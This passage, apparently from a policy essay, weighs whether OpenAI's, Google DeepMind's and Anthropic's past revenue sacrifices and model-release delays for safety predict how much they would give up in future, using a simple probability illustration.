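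The gap in OpenAI's range was short. GPT-6.1 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by 18 November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Google's newest model. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion that month. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% for six weeks, the company gave up about $290 million in revenue. OpenAI also had more to gain than usual from looking responsible, because the announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump to sign the accord on self-policing.

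There is no comparably clear case of Google DeepMind giving up revenue or market position. In the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, it released four models while OpenAI was replacing one it had withheld. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because Google's models may have passed their tests. But it does show that a developer that withholds a model risks losing waiting customers to a rival that releases models quickly.

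### Does one sacrifice predict the next?

When a company sacrifices revenue or market position for safety, it shows that it will give up at least that much, but not how much more it would give up. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 50 would give up less than $100 million for safety, 30 would give up between $100 million and $1 billion, 15 between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 5 even more. An observer then sees one of them give up $100 million, net of anything it gained in return. The chance that this developer would give up $1 billion doubles from 20% to 40%, and the chance that it would give up $10 billion also doubles, but only from 5% to 10%.

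Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this pattern. Its dispute with the Pentagon peaked that month, and it also withdrew its general promise to pause development. Refusing the Pentagon put a contract and some government business at risk, whereas a pause might have lasted years and lost the company its place among the leading developers. A company can sincerely refuse to help with surveillance and still be unwilling to stop building more powerful models.

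Anthropic's early delay in releasing Claude did not predict lasting restraint either. Some critics say the company's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it would only release second-best models. By March 2024, it was presenting Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors' models on most common tests. Anthropic also had less reason to wait by then, because ChatGPT had already started the race that the company said it wanted to avoid.

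*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that the binding commitment existed when investors valued the company at $183 billion and was gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion. The title's description fits Anthropic's record, but it would fit almost any record, because a critic can always call a kept promise affordable afterwards. It becomes a prediction only if someone says in advance how large a loss would make Anthropic break a promise.

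Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic always paid too little attention in its safety policies to the ordinary harms of current AI, such as chatbot errors. The company's sacrifices don't address her criticism, because giving up Chinese customers or a military contract doesn't make a chatbot more accurate.

The cases support narrower forecasts. Anthropic has twice turned away customers because of what they might do with its models, so it is likely to do so again when the lost sales are a few per cent of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back a model for weeks, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026, is similar. No leading developer has yet stayed off the market for a long period while a rival sold a better model, so these delays are little help in judging whether one would.
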